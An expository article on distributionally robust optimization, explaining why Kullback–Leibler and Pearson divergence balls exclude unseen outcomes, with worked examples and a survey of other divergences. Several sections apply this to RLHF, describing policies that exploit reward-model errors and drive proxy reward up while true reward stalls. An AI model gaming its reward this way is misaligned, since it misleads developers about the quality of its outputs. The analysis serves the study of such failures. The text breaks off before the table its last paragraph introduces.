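# Support mismatch: why f-divergence balls leave out the outputs an optimizer finds

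## Ambiguity sets, and a policy that chooses its own test data

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the probability distribution of outcomes is not known exactly. The decision-maker specifies a set of candidate distributions, called the ambiguity set, and looks for the decision with the best average result under the worst candidate. The method comes from operations research, where the decision might be an order for stock or a portfolio of shares. In machine learning, the decision is usually the choice of a model, and the ambiguity set holds the distributions of data that might occur after training. DRO protects only against distributions in the set. Support mismatch occurs when a model is used on outcomes that had zero probability under its training distribution, and several widely used ambiguity sets exclude every distribution that allows this.

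### The game against nature

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, give the problem in a form equivalent to

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ell(x, Z)\right].$$

The decision x comes from the set X of available decisions, and ℓ(x, Z) is its loss when the uncertain outcome is Z. E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] is the average loss when Z follows the distribution P, and 𝒫 is the ambiguity set. For each x, the inner maximum finds the distribution in 𝒫 with the largest average loss. The outer minimum then selects the x for which this largest average loss is smallest.

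Distributionally robust optimization is usually described as a game between two players. The decision-maker picks x, and then a second player, conventionally called "nature", replies with the worst distribution in the ambiguity set. Nature has no motives and is a device for reasoning about the worst case. Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximization nature's subproblem. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) traces the approach back to John von Neumann's game theory.

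Nature chooses P after x is fixed, so it can choose the P in the ambiguity set that is worst for x. If x* is the best decision and v is the value of the game, then the average loss of x* is at most v under every P in the set, including one chosen with full knowledge of x*. The bound does not apply to a P outside the set.

A larger ambiguity set 𝒫 makes the solution more cautious. If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, the problem reduces to ordinary stochastic optimization. If it contains every distribution on some set of outcomes, the worst-case distribution can put all its probability on the worst outcome, and the problem becomes classical robust optimization, which doesn't use probabilities. DRO covers the cases between these two.

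### From known moments to balls around the data

Researchers usually date the field from Herbert Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958). A seller has to order stock before learning the demand, knowing only the mean and variance of its distribution. Scarf's ambiguity set contains every demand distribution with that mean and variance. *A Minimax Ordering Policy for the Infinite Stage Dynamic Inventory Problem* later extended the idea to infinitely many periods, where the demand distribution may change from one period to the next, and described the seller's position as a zero-sum game against nature.

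For decades, most work on DRO used sets of this type, which fix only a few moments (averages of powers of Z). Very different distributions can share those moments. Demand that is either 80 or 120, with equal probability, has mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and a bell curve centred on 100 can have the same mean and standard deviation. Gao and Kleywegt report that the worst case in Scarf's problem is a two-point distribution, and that an order that guards against it does poorly under more likely patterns of demand. They also find it odd to assume that someone knows the moments exactly and nothing else. A decision-maker more often has a record of past observations.

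Such a record suggests a different construction. Take the distribution of the data as the centre, call it the nominal distribution Q, and admit every P that lies close enough to it:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{P : D(P, Q) \le r\}.$$

This is a ball of radius r. If D is zero only when the two distributions are equal, a ball of radius zero contains only Q. D might be an f-divergence, which compares the probabilities that P and Q give to the same outcome, or a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn Q into P.

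Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, gave the radius of an f-divergence ball a statistical meaning. Suppose that N independent observations fall into m categories, and let Q be the observed frequencies. For large N, the ball contains the true distribution with probability of about 1 − α if its radius is

$$r = \frac{f''(1)}{2N}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,1-\alpha},$$

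where f''(1) is the curvature at 1 of the function that defines the divergence, and the last factor is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best-known member of the family, the curvature is 1. Five categories, 100 observations and 95 percent confidence then give a radius of about 0.047, and 10,000 observations give about 0.0005.

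The derivation assumes that past and future observations come from the same unknown source. A ball of this radius accounts for sampling error, so it shrinks as data accumulate. The derivation gives no reason to think that a distribution from another source lies inside the ball.

### Support and absolute continuity

Whether a distribution can lie inside a given ball often depends on which outcomes it makes possible. The support of a discrete distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. Take a coin toss with the outcomes heads, tails and edge, and let Q = (0.5, 0.5, 0):

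- P = (0.9, 0.1, 0) is absolutely continuous with respect to Q.
- P = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is not, because Q rules out the edge and P does not.

The heavily biased coin is absolutely continuous with respect to Q because the definition depends only on which outcomes have nonzero probability. The nearly fair coin is not, because it can land on its edge, which has probability zero under Q. The relation is not symmetric, since Q is absolutely continuous with respect to the nearly fair coin.

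For discrete distributions, the condition holds exactly when the support of P lies inside the support of Q. For continuous variables, the support is the smallest closed set with probability one, and containment is not enough. For example, a distribution that puts all its probability on 0.5 has its support inside the interval from 0 to 1, which is the support of the uniform distribution on that interval. But the uniform distribution gives the point 0.5 probability zero, so absolute continuity fails.

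### Reward models and the policies that optimize them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, is a setting where the support of the test distribution is in doubt. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model to imitate example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people which response in each pair they prefer, and use these preferences to fit a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score. The fit assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. In the third step, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's policy, which assigns a probability to each possible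 response to a prompt. The adjustment aims to raise the score, usually with a penalty for diverging from the starting model, called the reference policy.

The score is a proxy reward, used in place of the true reward. The true reward is the actual quality of the response, which nobody observes directly. A response's proxy error is its proxy reward minus its true reward, so a positive error means the reward model overrates the response.

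Raising the proxy reward need not raise the true reward. To measure the gap without the cost of collecting many human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxies on its labels. As a policy optimized a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao et al. attribute the fall mainly to samples drifting out of the proxy's training distribution. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

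Later work has found the same pattern with other proxies. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls while the true reward stayed near zero. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contain apologies, and the policy then exploited this error.

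### Test data that depend on the model

Supervised learning ordinarily assumes that the model does not affect the distribution of the test data, just as today's forecast does not affect tomorrow's rain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey cases where this assumption fails. For example, a forecast of light traffic on a road draws drivers onto it. They model such cases with a distribution map, which assigns to each model with parameters θ the distribution D(θ) that results from deploying it. The relevant loss is then that of model θ on D(θ), so changing the model also changes the test distribution.

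A reward model also influences its own test data, because it has to be accurate on the outputs of the policy that optimizes it, and a different reward model would have led to a different policy. This dependence is more adversarial than in the traffic case. Drivers respond to a forecast for their own reasons, whereas the training algorithm selects for high proxy reward, which is true reward plus proxy error. Among equally good outputs, it therefore favours the one the reward model overrates most.

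The test distribution can also move abruptly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a guarantee that repeated retraining converges, but it requires that a small change in the model cause only a small change in the data. An optimizer that always produces the top-scoring output violates this condition, because when two outputs nearly tie, a tiny change in their scores can switch the policy from one to the other.

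More comparisons of the original kind do not fully solve the problem. Ackermann and colleagues show that if no reward model in the chosen class matches human preferences exactly, the model that best fits the starting policy's responses is in general not the one that best fits a later policy's responses, even with unlimited data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analyse an idealized model with normally distributed true rewards. In that model, the maximum gain in true reward that M comparisons can support grows only like the square root of log M, however far the policy moves from its reference. Squaring the number of comparisons therefore multiplies the maximum gain by about 1.4.

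*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies DRO to this pipeline by choosing the reward model with the smallest loss under the worst distribution within a set radius of the preference data. The paper addresses changes in the prompts that users send, which differ from the shift that occurs when a policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Its algorithm computes the worst-case distribution by reweighting the examples in each training batch.

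The bound v applies to the policy's output distribution as long as that distribution belongs to the ambiguity set, even though the policy adapts to the reward model. Nature also moves second in the DRO game, and v holds for every distribution in the set, regardless of who chose it or why.

### Five outputs

Suppose a prompt has five possible responses, A to E. The nominal distribution Q is the frequency of each response among those that people compared. E never appeared, so nothing in the training data constrained the reward model's score for it.

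| Output | Probability under Q | Proxy error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| E | 0 | 5 |

The mean error under Q is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.16. A developer who tests the reward model on fresh samples from Q will get a mean error close to 0.16 however many they draw, because E never appears among them.

Optimizing the proxy favors E. If all five responses have the same true reward, E has the highest proxy score by a wide margin, and it keeps the highest score as long as its true reward is less than 4.6 below that of every other response. A policy that always produces E has a mean error of 5, about thirty times the mean error under Q. Even a policy that gives E a probability of only 0.1 and divides the rest among the other responses in the same proportions as Q has a mean error of 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.644,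 about four times the mean error under Q.

In the min-max formula, the reward model is the decision x, which is already fixed, and the proxy error is the loss. Only the inner maximization remains, which finds the largest mean error under any distribution over A to E in the ambiguity set. This maximum bounds the optimized policy's mean error only if the set contains that policy's distribution. The next step is to determine which ambiguity sets contain a distribution that produces E.

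## Why a Kullback–Leibler ball cannot contain an unseen output

A ball in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence contains no distribution that ever produces E, however large its radius. The same is true for Pearson chi-squared divergence. Both are f-divergences, and the proof follows from the definition of an f-divergence.

### The f-divergence formula

Let outcome i have probability p_i under P and q_i under Q. The ratio t = p_i/q_i equals 1 when the two agree and exceeds 1 when P makes the outcome more likely. A convex function f with f(1) = 0 converts this ratio into a penalty. The divergence is the average penalty under Q, plus a term for the outcomes that Q rules out:

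$$D_f(P,Q) = \sum_{i:\,q_i>0} q_i\, f\!\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right) + c_f \sum_{i:\,q_i=0} p_i, \qquad c_f = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{f(t)}{t}.$$

The growth constant of f, c_f, is the amount added to the divergence per unit of probability that P places where Q has none. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) gives the same formula for general distributions, with an integral in place of the first sum.

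The KL divergence comes from f(t) = t log t − t + 1, and the Pearson chi-squared divergence from f(t) = (t − 1)². If P stays within the support of Q, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \chi^2(P,Q)=\sum_i \frac{(p_i-q_i)^2}{q_i}.$$

In the running example, a policy that produces each of the responses A to D with probability 0.25 has a KL divergence from Q of about 0.12 (with natural logarithms) and a Pearson divergence of about 0.30. A policy that always produces D, which has probability 0.1 under Q, has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.30, and a Pearson divergence of 9.

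### Any probability on E makes the divergence infinite

Let P give E a probability ε greater than zero. Since Q gives E probability zero, the ratio p/q is undefined on E. To see what the penalty should be, suppose instead that Q gives E a small probability δ, and then let δ shrink to zero.

1. The contribution of E to the divergence is δ f(ε/δ). With t = ε/δ, this equals ε f(t)/t.
2. As δ shrinks, t grows without limit, so the contribution approaches ε times the growth constant.
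3. For KL, f(t)/t = log t − 1 + 1/t. For Pearson, f(t)/t = t − 2 + 1/t. Both expressions grow without limit, so both growth constants are infinite.
4. The other outcomes cannot offset this, because neither function f is ever negative.

The divergence is therefore infinite for every positive ε, so no ball of finite radius contains P. A policy that produces E once in a billion responses is outside the ball, and so is a policy that always produces it.

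One might suspect that the infinity is only a convention for dividing by zero. A second proof avoids the division. Kuhn and colleagues give a formula for the KL divergence that contains no ratio of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sup_g\left\{\mathbb{E}_P[g]-\log\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{g}\right]\right\},$$

where g ranges over all bounded functions of the outcome. Choose the g that equals some number c on E and zero elsewhere. Under Q, g is zero with probability one, so the second term is log 1 = 0. The first term is cε. The KL divergence is thus at least cε, and since c can be any number, it is infinite. The corresponding formula for Pearson subtracts the mean of g under Q and a quarter of its variance under Q. Both are zero for this g, and the same conclusion follows. The argument works for any event with probability zero under Q, on continuous as well as discrete outcome spaces.

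Every distribution in a KL or Pearson ball is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to Q. If the set of outcomes is finite, a large enough ball contains every such distribution. In the example, no distribution over A to D has a KL divergence above 2.30 or a Pearson divergence above 9, so increasing the radius beyond these values adds no distributions to the ball.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*, warn against a radius so small that the set leaves out the true distribution. The usual remedy is a larger radius, but no radius is large enough for a Kullback–Leibler ball to include a distribution that produces E. This result depends on the divergence. Balls defined by a divergence with a finite growth constant, such as total variation, include some distributions that produce E.

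### The worst case is an exponential reweighting of Q

The exclusion proof shows which distributions nature cannot choose. It is also possible to work out exactly which one it does choose in a KL ball. Write ℓ_i for the loss of outcome i, and for any positive number λ define

$$P_\lambda(i) = \frac{q_i\,e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda=\sum_j q_j\,e^{\ell_j/\lambda}.$$

This distribution is Q with each outcome's probability multiplied by exp(loss/λ), then rescaled to sum to one. A small λ shifts probability strongly toward high losses, and a very large λ leaves Q almost unchanged.

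To show that the worst case has this form, take any P with a finite KL divergence from Q. The definition of P_λ gives log(p_i/P_λ(i)) = log(p_i/q_i) − ℓ_i/λ + log Z_λ. Averaging this under P and rearranging yields

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P,Q) + \lambda\log Z_\lambda - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P,P_\lambda).$$

For any P in the ball, the first term is at most λr. The last term is never positive and is zero only if P = P_λ. The mean loss is therefore at most λr + λ log Z_λ. If P_λ has a divergence of exactly r, it reaches this bound, and no other distribution in the ball does.

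*GAV* (2026), which describes an environment for AI agents that run experiments on differential equations, uses the same rearrangement for a related problem. There, nature pays a penalty for divergence in place of a fixed limit, and the exponential reweighting is again the only solution. Shapiro (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming*, derives the value of the worst case from a Lagrangian:

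$$\max_{P:\,\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \inf_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right]\right\}.$$

The losses enter the right-hand side only through an average under Q, so the error of E contributes 0 × e^{5/λ}, which is zero. The worst case would be the same if that error were five million.

The next table applies the formula to the running example.

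| λ | Radius r | A | B | C | D | E | Worst mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no reweighting | 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.348 | 0.319 | 0.174 | 0.159 | 0 | 0.179 |
| 0.2 | 0.162 | 0.259 | 0.321 | 0.130 | 0.290 | 0 | 0.219 |
| 0.1 | 0.767 | 0.117 | 0.238 | 0.058 | 0.587 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.05 | 1.946 | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.005 | 0.935 | 0 | 0.386 |
| limit at 0 | 2.303 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.400 |

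As the radius grows, probability moves to D, which has the largest error among the responses that people compared. B first gains and then loses probability, because its error of 0.2 is above the mean error at small radii and below it at larger ones. From a radius of 2.303 onward, the worst-case distribution puts all its probability on D, and the worst mean error stays at 0.4.

A developer who used this ball would get a bound of at most 0.4 for a policy whose mean error may be 5. The policy from the previous section that gives E a probability of only 0.1 also exceeds the bound, with a mean error of 0.644.

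*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) presents KL balls as a milder alternative to the minimax rule of the statistician Abraham Wald, which guards against the single worst outcome. For the five responses, Wald's rule would put all the probability on E. As the radius of the KL ball grows, its worst case moves probability toward D, the worst outcome in the support of Q, but never puts any on E.

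The Pearson ball leads to a different reweighting, in which the factor applied to each probability rises linearly with the loss and is never below zero. The same restriction applies, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

### A perfect fit gives a perfect certificate

In practice, Q is often the empirical distribution, which gives each of N training examples a probability of 1/N. Nature cannot leave the support of Q, so it can only assign new weights to the training examples. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so

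$$\max_{P:\,\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;\le\;\max_{1\le i\le N}\ell_i.$$

If a model has zero loss on every training example, the right-hand side is zero, so the worst-case loss is zero at every radius. This value is worthless as a certificate, meaning an upper bound on the expected loss on new data, because a lookup table that stores the training answers and returns nonsense for every other input would also have a worst-case loss of zero.

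Large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the problem arises in ordinary use. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* using a related method, group DRO. They divided the training data into known groups and minimized the largest average loss of any group. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, and during training group DRO also only reweights the examples.

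The first dataset, Waterbirds, places photographed birds on new backgrounds. Waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land, so a network can learn to classify the background instead of the bird. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. The second dataset, CelebA, contains faces in which hair colour correlates with gender. The third, MultiNLI, contains sentence pairs in which words such as "never" correlate with contradiction.

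When Sagawa and colleagues trained the networks to convergence, both ordinary training and group DRO reached at least 99 percent accuracy on the training examples of even the worst group, but test accuracy was much lower. They then stopped training early, before the networks could fit the data perfectly. The table gives the worst group's test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary, to convergence | Group DRO, to convergence | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
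|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

At convergence, group DRO did no better than ordinary training on CelebA and barely better on MultiNLI. It gained 17 points on Waterbirds, although the paper's text describes the two methods as performing similarly. With early stopping, it did far better than ordinary training on all three datasets. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the two image datasets, but not on MultiNLI. These measures work because they keep the training losses above zero, so the losses still differ between groups and reweighting can have an effect.

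Later theory explained why the weights matter so little at convergence. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) considers every method that trains on a weighted average of the sample losses, even if the weights change at each step. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.) In the simplest case, the model is linear with more parameters than examples, the loss is the squared error, and the training inputs are linearly independent. Each training step then changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs, which lies in the same subspace whatever the weights are. From a given starting point, only one set of parameters reachable through that subspace fits all the examples exactly, so any weighting scheme that drives the training error to zero ends at the same model as ordinary training.

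Zhai and colleagues confirmed this on six images of handwritten digits, where ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They also proved an approximate version for very wide neural networks, provided that the weight of every example settles at a positive value. Regularization changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to lower training performance significantly, as Sagawa and colleagues had found in practice.

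Reweighting can fail to change a classifier even without a perfect fit. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, analysed f-divergence balls when the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The worst-case distribution then moves probability from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. The amount it can move depends only on the radius and the error rate under Q. For example, in a KL ball of radius 0.1, a classifier with a 5 percent error rate has a worst-case error rate of about 17 percent, and one with a 10 percent error rate has a worst case of about 26 percent. Hu and colleagues proved that classifiers keep the same order as long as the worst-case error rate is below 100 percent, so the classifier with the lowest worst-case error also has the lowest ordinary error.

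Training usually relies on a smooth substitute for this loss, and they proved related results for several common substitutes. They attributed the problem partly to the flexibility of the set, which includes every reweighting of individual examples that the radius allows. A KL ball can thus allow too many reweightings of familiar examples while excluding unfamiliar ones entirely. As a remedy, they built assumptions about the structure of the shift into the set.

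Developers now commonly evaluate group-robust methods on held-out data. The typical procedure, described in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026), is to train one model for each candidate strength of reweighting and compare each model's largest group loss on a validation set. A model that only memorizes its training data no longer passes this test. But the validation examples come from the same groups as the training examples, so the test does not cover a response like E, which belongs to none of those groups.

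### Continuous outcomes

A KL ball around the empirical distribution includes only distributions over the training examples. When the outcome is continuous, as with a waiting time or a share price, the ball therefore contains the true distribution with probability zero, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*. This holds even if future observations come from the same source as the training sample.

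Every distribution in the ball puts all its probability on the N observed values. A distribution with a density gives any finite set of values probability zero, so it lies outside the ball. Collecting more data does not help, because the set of observed values is still finite. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn argue slightly differently, noting that every distribution in the ball must give each training sample positive probability. That phrasing fits the reversed divergence KL(Q, P), but the conclusion is the same in both directions.

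Breuer and Csiszár raised a similar objection to their own use of KL balls in financial risk measurement. They asked how one can be sure that the process behind the data is not discrete when the estimated distribution is continuous. They answered that one can add distributions to the set if they give expected values close to those already allowed, and that doing so barely changes the worst-case value.

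This answer works well when an unseen outcome has almost the same loss as a seen one. A waiting time of 10.01 minutes is unlikely to have a much higher loss than one of 10 minutes. The answer fails for E, whose error is more than ten times that of any response in the support of Q. Adding distributions that often produce E would greatly change the expected values, and hence the worst case.

### When reweighting is the right model

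KL balls can still be a good choice when the outcomes are familiar and only their frequencies are in doubt, which is often the case. A hospital may start to see more elderly patients, or chatbot users may start to ask previously rare questions more often. Such a shift stays within the support of Q, so a ball that reweights known cases describes it well. Using such a ball also avoids preparing for outcomes that cannot happen.

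*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to training language models. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so common and easy problems can dominate that average. The method sorts training prompts into bins by difficulty and is meant to reduce the loss in the worst bin. Because the goal is good performance on any mix of these bins, the method does not need outcomes from outside the data.

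The case for f-divergence balls is also strong when there are only finitely many outcomes and the data cover them. The ball is then a confidence set, as in the construction of Ben-Tal and colleagues. They also show that the resulting robust versions of linear problems can be solved efficiently for nearly all the common f-divergences. With the Pearson divergence, for example, the robust problem is a conic quadratic program, a standard type with fast solvers.

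The ball's confidence level, however, is a large-sample approximation, and it can be wrong when the sample misses a possible scenario. Suppose scenario E has a true probability of 0.01. A sample of 100 observations misses it with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The true distribution then has infinite KL divergence from the observed frequencies and lies outside the ball, even if the nominal confidence is 95 percent. With 1,000 observations, the chance of missing E falls to about 0.004 percent.

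A KL ball can also give a valid bound when it does not contain the true distribution. For a small radius, the worst-case mean is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]+\sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}_Q(\ell)}.$$

If r = z²/(2N), where z is a quantile of the normal distribution, the second term becomes z times the standard error of the mean. The worst case is then close to the usual upper confidence bound for the mean. In the running example, the standard deviation of the error under Q is about 0.092. For 100 observations and 95 percent confidence, z is 1.645 and the bound is about 0.175.

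Kuhn and colleagues report more general results of this kind. For the reversed KL divergence, Lam showed that a radius shrinking in proportion to 1/N gives the least conservative confidence bound as N grows, and Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong obtained similar guarantees for a broader class of f-divergences. These results cover continuous outcomes, so Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's objection does not refute them. But they assume that new outcomes come from the same source as the sample, and a policy trained to maximize the proxy reward breaks that assumption.

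The worst case over a KL ball is easy to compute. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) represents a statistician's uncertainty by a finite number of weighted random draws and finds the worst weights in a KL ball. This requires only the loss at each draw and a search over a single number, λ. Because the calculation uses only the losses at those draws, its result cannot depend on the loss anywhere else.

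How much this matters depends on how many of the relevant outcomes the data contain. Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2021), in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, examine electricity, gas and transport networks whose components occasionally fail. A network with n such components has 2^n possible failure states, which is more than a billion for n = 30. The outcome space is finite, as Ben-Tal and colleagues require, but the historical record contains only a tiny fraction of it. Every distribution in an f-divergence ball of the KL type assigns zero probability to the other states, including rare but very damaging combinations of failures. Subramanyam and colleagues therefore reject such balls for this problem.

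## Which f-divergences admit unseen outputs, and at what price

Kullback–Leibler and Pearson balls contain only distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to Q. This is often said of f-divergence balls in general, but it is false for several other well-known f-divergences, such as total variation and the Hellinger distance. Balls in those divergences contain some policies that produce E, and the radius limits how often they can do so.

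The mistake is easy to make because many texts define an f-divergence as the average of f(p/q) under Q if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and as infinity otherwise. Kuhn and colleagues derive this definition from the general one only for functions f with an infinite growth constant.

### Finite and infinite growth constants

If P gives total probability s to outcomes that have probability zero under Q, the general formula for an f-divergence adds c_f s to the sum over the support of Q. If the growth constant c_f is finite, so is this term, and P can lie inside the ball. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the version for continuous outcomes. They split P into a part that has a density with respect to Q and a part that lies where Q has no probability. Each unit of probability in the second part again adds c_f.

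| Divergence | f(t) | f(0) | Growth constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | t log t − t + 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Pearson chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 1 | infinite |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | −log t + t − 1 | infinite | 1 |
| Neyman chi-squared | (t − 1)²/t | infinite | 1 |

The growth constant is finite when f grows no faster than a straight line. The Cressie–Read family has a parameter β and approaches reverse KL as β goes to 0 and KL as β goes to 1. At β = 2 it equals half the Pearson divergence. Its growth constant is 1/(1 − β) for β between 0 and 1, and infinite for β of 1 or more. The constant is 2 at β = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

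Different sources give different growth constants for the same divergence. Love and Bayraksan note in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs* that adding any multiple b(t − 1) of t − 1 to f leaves the divergence between two probability distributions unchanged. P gives the outcomes in the support of Q a total probability of 1 − s, so the sum changes by b(1 − s) − b = −bs. The growth constant rises by b, so the last term changes by +bs, and the two changes cancel.

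For example, some authors define reverse KL with f(t) = −log t, whose growth constant is 0. Unseen outputs still increase the divergence, because P has to take their probability from outcomes that Q allows, which increases the sum over those outcomes. Adding b(t − 1) to f cannot make a finite constant infinite, so whether a ball admits unseen outputs does not depend on b.

### What a share of unseen output costs

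Suppose a policy produces outputs outside the support of Q with total probability ε. Its divergence from Q is smallest if it keeps the other outputs in their original proportions, so that each ratio p/q equals 1 − ε. This follows from the convexity of f, since the average of f(p/q) under Q is at least f evaluated at the average ratio. The lowest possible divergence is therefore

$$f(1-\varepsilon)+c_f\,\varepsilon.$$

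A ball contains a policy with an unseen share of ε exactly when this price is no larger than the radius.

| Divergence | Price of a share ε | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ε | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.99 |
| Hellinger | 2 − 2√(1 − ε) | 0.103 | 0.586 | 1.80 |
| Reverse KL | −log(1 − ε) | 0.105 | 0.693 | 4.61 |
| Neyman chi-squared | ε/(1 − ε) | 0.111 | 1.000 | 99 |

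When the share ε is small, the four divergences are nearly equal. As ε approaches 1, the Hellinger divergence stays below 2, while the reverse KL and Neyman divergences grow without limit.

When an f-divergence admits unseen outputs, how much they increase the divergence depends on the total probability the policy puts on them, regardless of which outputs they are. A response that differs from a training example by one comma increases it as much as a page of random characters with the same probability. Gao and Kleywegt observe this for reverse KL balls, where the radius alone determines how much probability can move to an outcome, however extreme it is.

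### Reversing the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(P, Q) averages log(P/Q) under P, and the reverse divergence KL(Q, P) averages log(Q/P) under Q. Swapping the arguments of any f-divergence replaces f(t) with t f(1/t), which swaps f(0) and the growth constant. These are 1 and infinity for KL, and the reverse for reverse KL.

The coin from the first section, with Q = (0.5, 0.5, 0) for heads, tails and edge, shows the effect:

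- The nearly fair coin P = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which can land on its edge, has infinite KL divergence from Q but a reverse KL divergence of only 0.11.
- A two-headed coin, P = (1, 0, 0), has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, and an infinite reverse KL divergence.

A KL ball excludes every distribution that adds an outcome to the support of Q, and a reverse KL ball excludes every distribution that removes one.

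Likelihood explains why a reverse KL ball can include distributions that give probability to unseen outputs. Let Q be the observed frequencies in N independent observations of a discrete outcome. The likelihood of P is the probability that P gives to those observations, and it equals e^(−N·KL(Q, P)) times the likelihood of Q. A reverse KL ball around Q therefore contains the distributions whose likelihood is high enough, as Kuhn and colleagues explain. If P gives an observed outcome probability zero, its likelihood is zero and the ball excludes it. Giving positive probability to an outcome that never occurred leaves less for the observed ones, which lowers the likelihood but doesn't by itself make it zero.

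If a sample of 100 observations misses the output with true probability 0.01 in the earlier scenario, every KL ball excludes the true distribution. But if the other frequencies match their true proportions, that distribution's reverse KL divergence is only −log 0.99, or about 0.010, which is well within the radius of 0.047 for 95 percent confidence with five categories.

The names of these divergences vary between papers. Reverse KL is also called "Burg entropy" and "likelihood divergence". Liu and colleagues put the nominal distribution first, so their "KL divergence" is reverse KL in the notation used here. Love and Bayraksan use "χ²-distance" for the Neyman divergence and "modified χ²-distance" for the Pearson divergence. To know whether a published method can include unseen outcomes, a reader has to check the formula.

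### Popping and suppressing scenarios

Love and Bayraksan classify f-divergences by how their balls allow the support to change. A divergence can "pop" a scenario, meaning its ball can give positive probability to one that has none under Q, only if its growth constant is finite. It can "suppress" a scenario, meaning its ball can give probability zero to one that Q allows, only if f(0) is finite.

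| | Can suppress | Cannot suppress |
|---|---|---|
| **Can pop** | Total variation, Hellinger | Reverse KL, Neyman chi-squared |
| **Cannot pop** | KL, Pearson chi-squared | J-divergence |

The J-divergence is the sum of KL and reverse KL, so it is infinite whenever either of them is.

Love and Bayraksan illustrate the classes with a small problem in electricity planning. A planner chooses the capacity of two generators before learning the demand and how much of the capacity will be available. The original problem has 1,280 scenarios, of which they drew six. They computed the best plan and its worst-case distribution, using the radius for 95 percent confidence. Each scenario has one observation in the first three rows of the table, but the most expensive scenario has none in the last row.

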